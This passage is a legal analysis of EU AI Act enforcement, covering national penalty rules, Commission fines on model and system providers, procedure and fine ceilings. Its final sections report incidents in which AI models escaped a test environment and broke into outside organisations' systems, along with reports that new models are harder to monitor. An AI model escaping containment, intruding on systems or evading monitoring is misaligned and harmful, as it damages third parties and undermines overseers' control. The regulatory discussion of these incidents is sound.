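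The most unusual part of the Polish law is the individual opinion. A company can describe a system it has or plans to introduce, explain why it believes the system is lawful, and ask KRiBSI to confirm this. KRiBSI has 30 days to answer, or 60 in very complex cases, and if it misses the deadline, the company's view counts as accepted. The opinion binds KRiBSI, and a company should not be worse off for following it. Gabriela Bar, a technology lawyer quoted by Rzeczpospolita, thinks this could be one of the law's most practical tools.

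A new and busy regulator might approve a banned practice by not replying in time, although a court probably would not let this override Article 5. The opinion also does not protect a company from fines in other countries, so a company selling the same system in Germany would still need to satisfy the German authorities.

### Can a firm be fined where there is no penalty law?

A member state that has not yet made its own penalty rules probably cannot impose fines under the AI Act, because Article 99(1) only requires member states to make such rules, as DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) pointed out.

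An authority could reply that Article 99(3) already makes breaches of Article 5 "subject to administrative fines" and that EU regulations apply directly. The KI-MIG seems to rest on this view, since it creates no separate offence for prohibited practices. But Germany still had to say who imposes the fines and how companies can challenge them. The GDPR expressly gives data protection authorities the power to fine, whereas the AI Act lets member states choose between authorities and courts, so without national rules it is unclear which body could impose the fines.

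A 2004 CJEU judgment, C-60/02, supports the company. An EU regulation prohibited the transit of counterfeit goods and required states to set penalties, but Austrian law apparently did not make transit an offence. The Court held that a state could not impose criminal penalties for conduct that its own law did not prohibit, even if that law fell short of what the EU required. Unlike Article 99, the regulation did not set maximum amounts, and the case concerned criminal penalties. The reasoning still fits fairly well, because the largest AI Act fines may count as criminal.

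Germany can fine a provider for a system it sells there, even if the provider is based in a member state without a penalty law. Market surveillance authorities act for their own territory, and the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's lead authority, which handles most cross-border cases for the whole EU. Local deployers, such as an employer that uses a banned system only on staff in its own country, benefit most when a state is late to pass its penalty law.

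Such an employer still faces other risks. A data protection authority can fine it if the system misuses personal data, and its staff can ask a court for an injunction. Article 110 of the AI Act, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the EU's rules on representative actions, so consumer organisations can now sue on behalf of many people at once for an injunction or compensation. That doesn't help employees, who are not acting as consumers. These alternatives also work badly for technical duties such as keeping documentation, because a breach may leave nobody with a loss to claim for.

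### Should the same breach cost the same everywhere?

The ceilings are the same across the EU, but the actual fines may differ. The draft law that Spain's government presented in March 2025 set a minimum fine of €7.5 million for prohibited practices, with gentler treatment for SMEs. If that minimum becomes law, the hypothetical call centre that analysed its agents' emotions would pay at least €7.5 million in Spain. Germany has no minimum, so the same company might pay €1 million there, or much more. Cullen International (2026) warned in April that national differences could significantly affect how consistently and effectively authorities enforce the Act.

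Leaving the procedure to member states makes sense because Danish courts and German regulators already have ways of handling fines, and replacing them for one law would cause delay and more litigation. The case for letting member states set different amounts is weaker. Illegal emotion recognition harms a worker about as much in one country as in another, and large differences in fines would give companies a reason to try risky systems first where fines are low.

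A shared method for calculating fines would remove much of the problem while leaving cases with national authorities. The EU's data protection authorities adopted one for the GDPR in 2023, with starting amounts based on seriousness and turnover. Member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they write and apply their penalty rules, but the guidelines listed in Article 96 explain what the duties mean and don't address how large fines should be.

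For now, these differences are mostly in the text of the laws, because there are no national fines to compare. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) concerns incidents at AI labs, and the Commission enforces the rules for those labs' models. If the annual reports under Article 99(11) are published, they should eventually show how much national fines differ.

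## When can the Commission fine an AI company itself?

The European Commission has been able to fine AI companies since 2 August 2026. It can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model under Article 101, and its AI Office can fine the operators of certain AI systems under Article 75c, up to the limits in Article 99. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot built on it can face either kind of fine. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies but had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

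### Fines for model providers

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
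- fails to take a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk
- fails to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

Most providers must document their models, and all must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

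A national authority might argue for strict liability under Article 99, but the Commission can't do so under Article 101, which requires intention or negligence. Article 101 is harsher in other respects. It has no lower ceiling for small firms, so an SME with a turnover of €4 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, compared with €120,000 for a breach in Article 99's middle tier. Its only protection from a fine that large is the general requirement of proportionality. The maximum fine for misleading information is also higher, at 3% of turnover instead of 1%.

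The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, including under a code of practice. This probably helps a company that signed the voluntary code for model providers and mostly followed it, but a company that signed and then ignored it might be fined more than one that never signed.

Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and never uses the word "undertaking". If an AI lab belongs to a much larger group, the case for counting the whole group's turnover is therefore weaker than under Article 99.

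### From a first question to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion released a powerful model without properly checking whether it could carry out cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out most of the procedure:

1. **Information request.** The Commission asks for documents and explanations. It doesn't need to open formal proceedings first.
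2. **Evaluation.** The Commission or independent experts test the model. The developer may have to hand over source code and model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), and give testers as much access as its own employees have. The Commission can also make it switch off logs that would show what the testers did.
3. **Opening of proceedings.** The Commission formally starts a case that may end in a fine. It has no fixed deadline for finishing.
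4. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission tells the developer what it thinks went wrong. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.
5. **Access to the file.** The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the other evidence unredacted, but they can't show it to the developer.
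6. **Decision.** The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the developer breaks its commitments or the model's risks change significantly.
7. **Review.** The developer can challenge a fine before the CJEU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The 21 days may be tight because the developer cannot see the file until it receives the preliminary findings, so it must both read and respond to the evidence in that time. It can ask for an extension.

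The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step, including a simple information request, restarts the five years. The overall limit is ten years, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence shows, at first sight, an infringement. The regulation provides for these orders only before proceedings open.

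A developer would probably challenge such an order. Article 101 lets the Commission write detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings, but it doesn't mention interim measures, so the developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already allows it to ask providers to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Fines for AI systems

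Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office is the only supervisor of two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same provider or corporate group supplies both. The second is systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines that the EU designates under the Digital Services Act.

National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise belong to the same-provider group: those related to products regulated under Annex I, those for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by financial institutions, police or border authorities. They also supervise most deployers. If an employer uses a developer's chatbot to sort job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

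Under Article 100, the European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than the Commission, can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. These ceilings are fixed sums because EU institutions have no turnover. Since the money goes back into the EU budget, the damage to an institution's reputation may matter more than the fine.

The AI Office has stronger powers to investigate AI systems than the Commission has to investigate AI models. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can't use these powers at a company's offices in San Francisco, but it can order the company to provide access to its AI system. It can also make the company pay supervision costs connected with a breach.

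A company under investigation can offer commitments, such as adding a safeguard by a certain date. If the AI Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends. If the company breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 75c applies Article 99's three tiers, its factors for setting fines and its relief for smaller firms. But it extends the €15 million tier to every applicable duty, including those not listed in Article 99(4), such as AI literacy. Suppose two firms sell similar tutoring chatbots, one built on its own model and the other on a licensed model, and neither does anything to train its staff. The AI Office could fine the firm with its own model under the €15 million tier, while the other would face only the penalty under national law, if any.

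The recitals cite the reach and impact of these systems as the reason for central supervision. That reason makes sense for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it doesn't explain why a small developer should face a higher fine for the same omission.

### What a €20 billion developer could pay

| Breach | Legal basis | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the model rules, or giving misleading information about the model | Article 101 | €600 million |
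| Prohibited practice by its system | Articles 75c and 99(3) | €1.4 billion |
| Breaking another duty for its system | Articles 75c and 99(4) | €600 million |
| Misleading information about its system, in reply to a request | Articles 75c and 99(5) | €200 million |
| Defying an order about its system | Article 75c(5) | About €2.7 million a day |

The €1.4 billion figure assumes that the higher ceiling for prohibited practices applies under Article 75c. This is the sensible reading, because the relevant paragraph applies Article 99(3), whose only purpose is to set that ceiling. The developer might argue for a maximum of €600 million, because the same paragraph's €15 million or 3% tier includes breaches of "any applicable provision" of the Act, which could literally cover prohibited practices too. This argument is weak because it would leave the reference to Article 99(3) without a purpose.

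The daily amount is a periodic penalty payment, which the AI Office can use to make a company submit to an inspection, answer a compulsory information request or carry out a correction. The cap is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, average daily turnover is about €54.8 million, so the cap is about €2.74 million a day. If "average daily" applied only to income, the cap could be 5% of annual turnover, or €1 billion, a day, which would use up the developer's annual turnover in 20 days. It's hard to believe the legislators intended this, and the payments must in any case be proportionate.

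At €2.74 million a day, the payments would pass €600 million after about 220 days. A company could rationally tolerate them for a few weeks while it disputed an order, but probably not for a year.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers, but it doesn't let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on them. The article mentions such payments when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its limitation rules, but neither grants the power to impose them.

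### Can one failure lead to both fines?

Suppose the developer never assessed whether its model could manipulate people, and its chatbot then manipulates users into ruinous investments. The missing assessment could breach the rules for models with systemic risk, and the chatbot's behaviour could be a prohibited practice. Together, the two fines could in theory reach €2 billion, which is 10% of the developer's turnover.

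Neither Article 99 nor Article 101 rules out this overlap. The Omnibus recitals discuss overlaps with criminal law and the Digital Services Act, but not this one.

The developer could rely on the general bar on double punishment. In one respect, it would have a stronger argument than a company fined under both the AI Act and data protection law. Because the Commission would be enforcing the same law twice, it would find it harder to say that the two fines serve different aims.

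The Commission's better argument for two fines is that they punish different conduct. A developer can skip a risk assessment without supplying a manipulative chatbot, and vice versa. This argument is weaker if a single act makes up both breaches, such as one false statement about a model and the chatbot built on it, and one fine would then be safer.

Even where both fines are lawful, the total has to be proportionate. Article 99's two factors on earlier fines don't quite cover a fine under Article 101, so the AI Office would probably have to consider that fine under the catch-all factor (e). The simplest solution would be to decide both cases together and check the combined amount.

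### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published in December by the privacy association IAPP. Borak (2026) reported two days later, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Reports that give October dates, such as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), concern questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents.

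Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, says the August document was titled "Simple request for information". That title doesn't necessarily mean a company can ignore the questions. The Omnibus expressly makes replies to a "simple request" voluntary for AI systems, but Article 101 has no such exception for models. Agence Europe also reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said information requests would become mandatory in August.

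In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the Commission before the news became public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these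 were new questions or more detail about October's.

Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies.

### Could the Commission fine OpenAI or Anthropic for these incidents?

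Fining the two companies for the break-ins themselves looks difficult. Both had disclosed the break-ins by 30 July, three days before Article 101 began to apply, so they could object that a fine would be retroactive.

They also have a defence based on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives the opposing view, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

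The exemption seems a good defence for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use, but a weaker one for a model already on the EU market. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission might also point out that the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as deliberate testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

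The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's risk assessment or security for a released model was still inadequate after 2 August. It could also fine a company for giving misleading answers to the formal requests. Either fine would avoid the retroactivity problem.

### How far should the Commission go?

In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called for the Commission to use its full powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk writes in a summary of the letter that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check their claims.

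In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

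The letter is right about checking, because although industry standards could help to define good practice, a regulator still has to find out whether companies follow them, and written answers come from the companies under suspicion. The Commission already has the legal power to test models in depth, so it may be limited more by its staff numbers. Before the powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, little more than one person for each company that received a request in August.

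The case for an early fine is less clear. A large penalty for incidents that companies reported themselves could make others slower to report. Article 99 requires authorities to consider how they learned of an infringement, but Article 101 doesn't list this factor. The Commission could therefore give credit for reporting only through its general assessment. It shouldn't give too much credit, since providers of the most powerful models are already required to report serious incidents. If the companies' containment is still weak, requiring them to fix it and testing the result would probably improve safety more than a fine alone.
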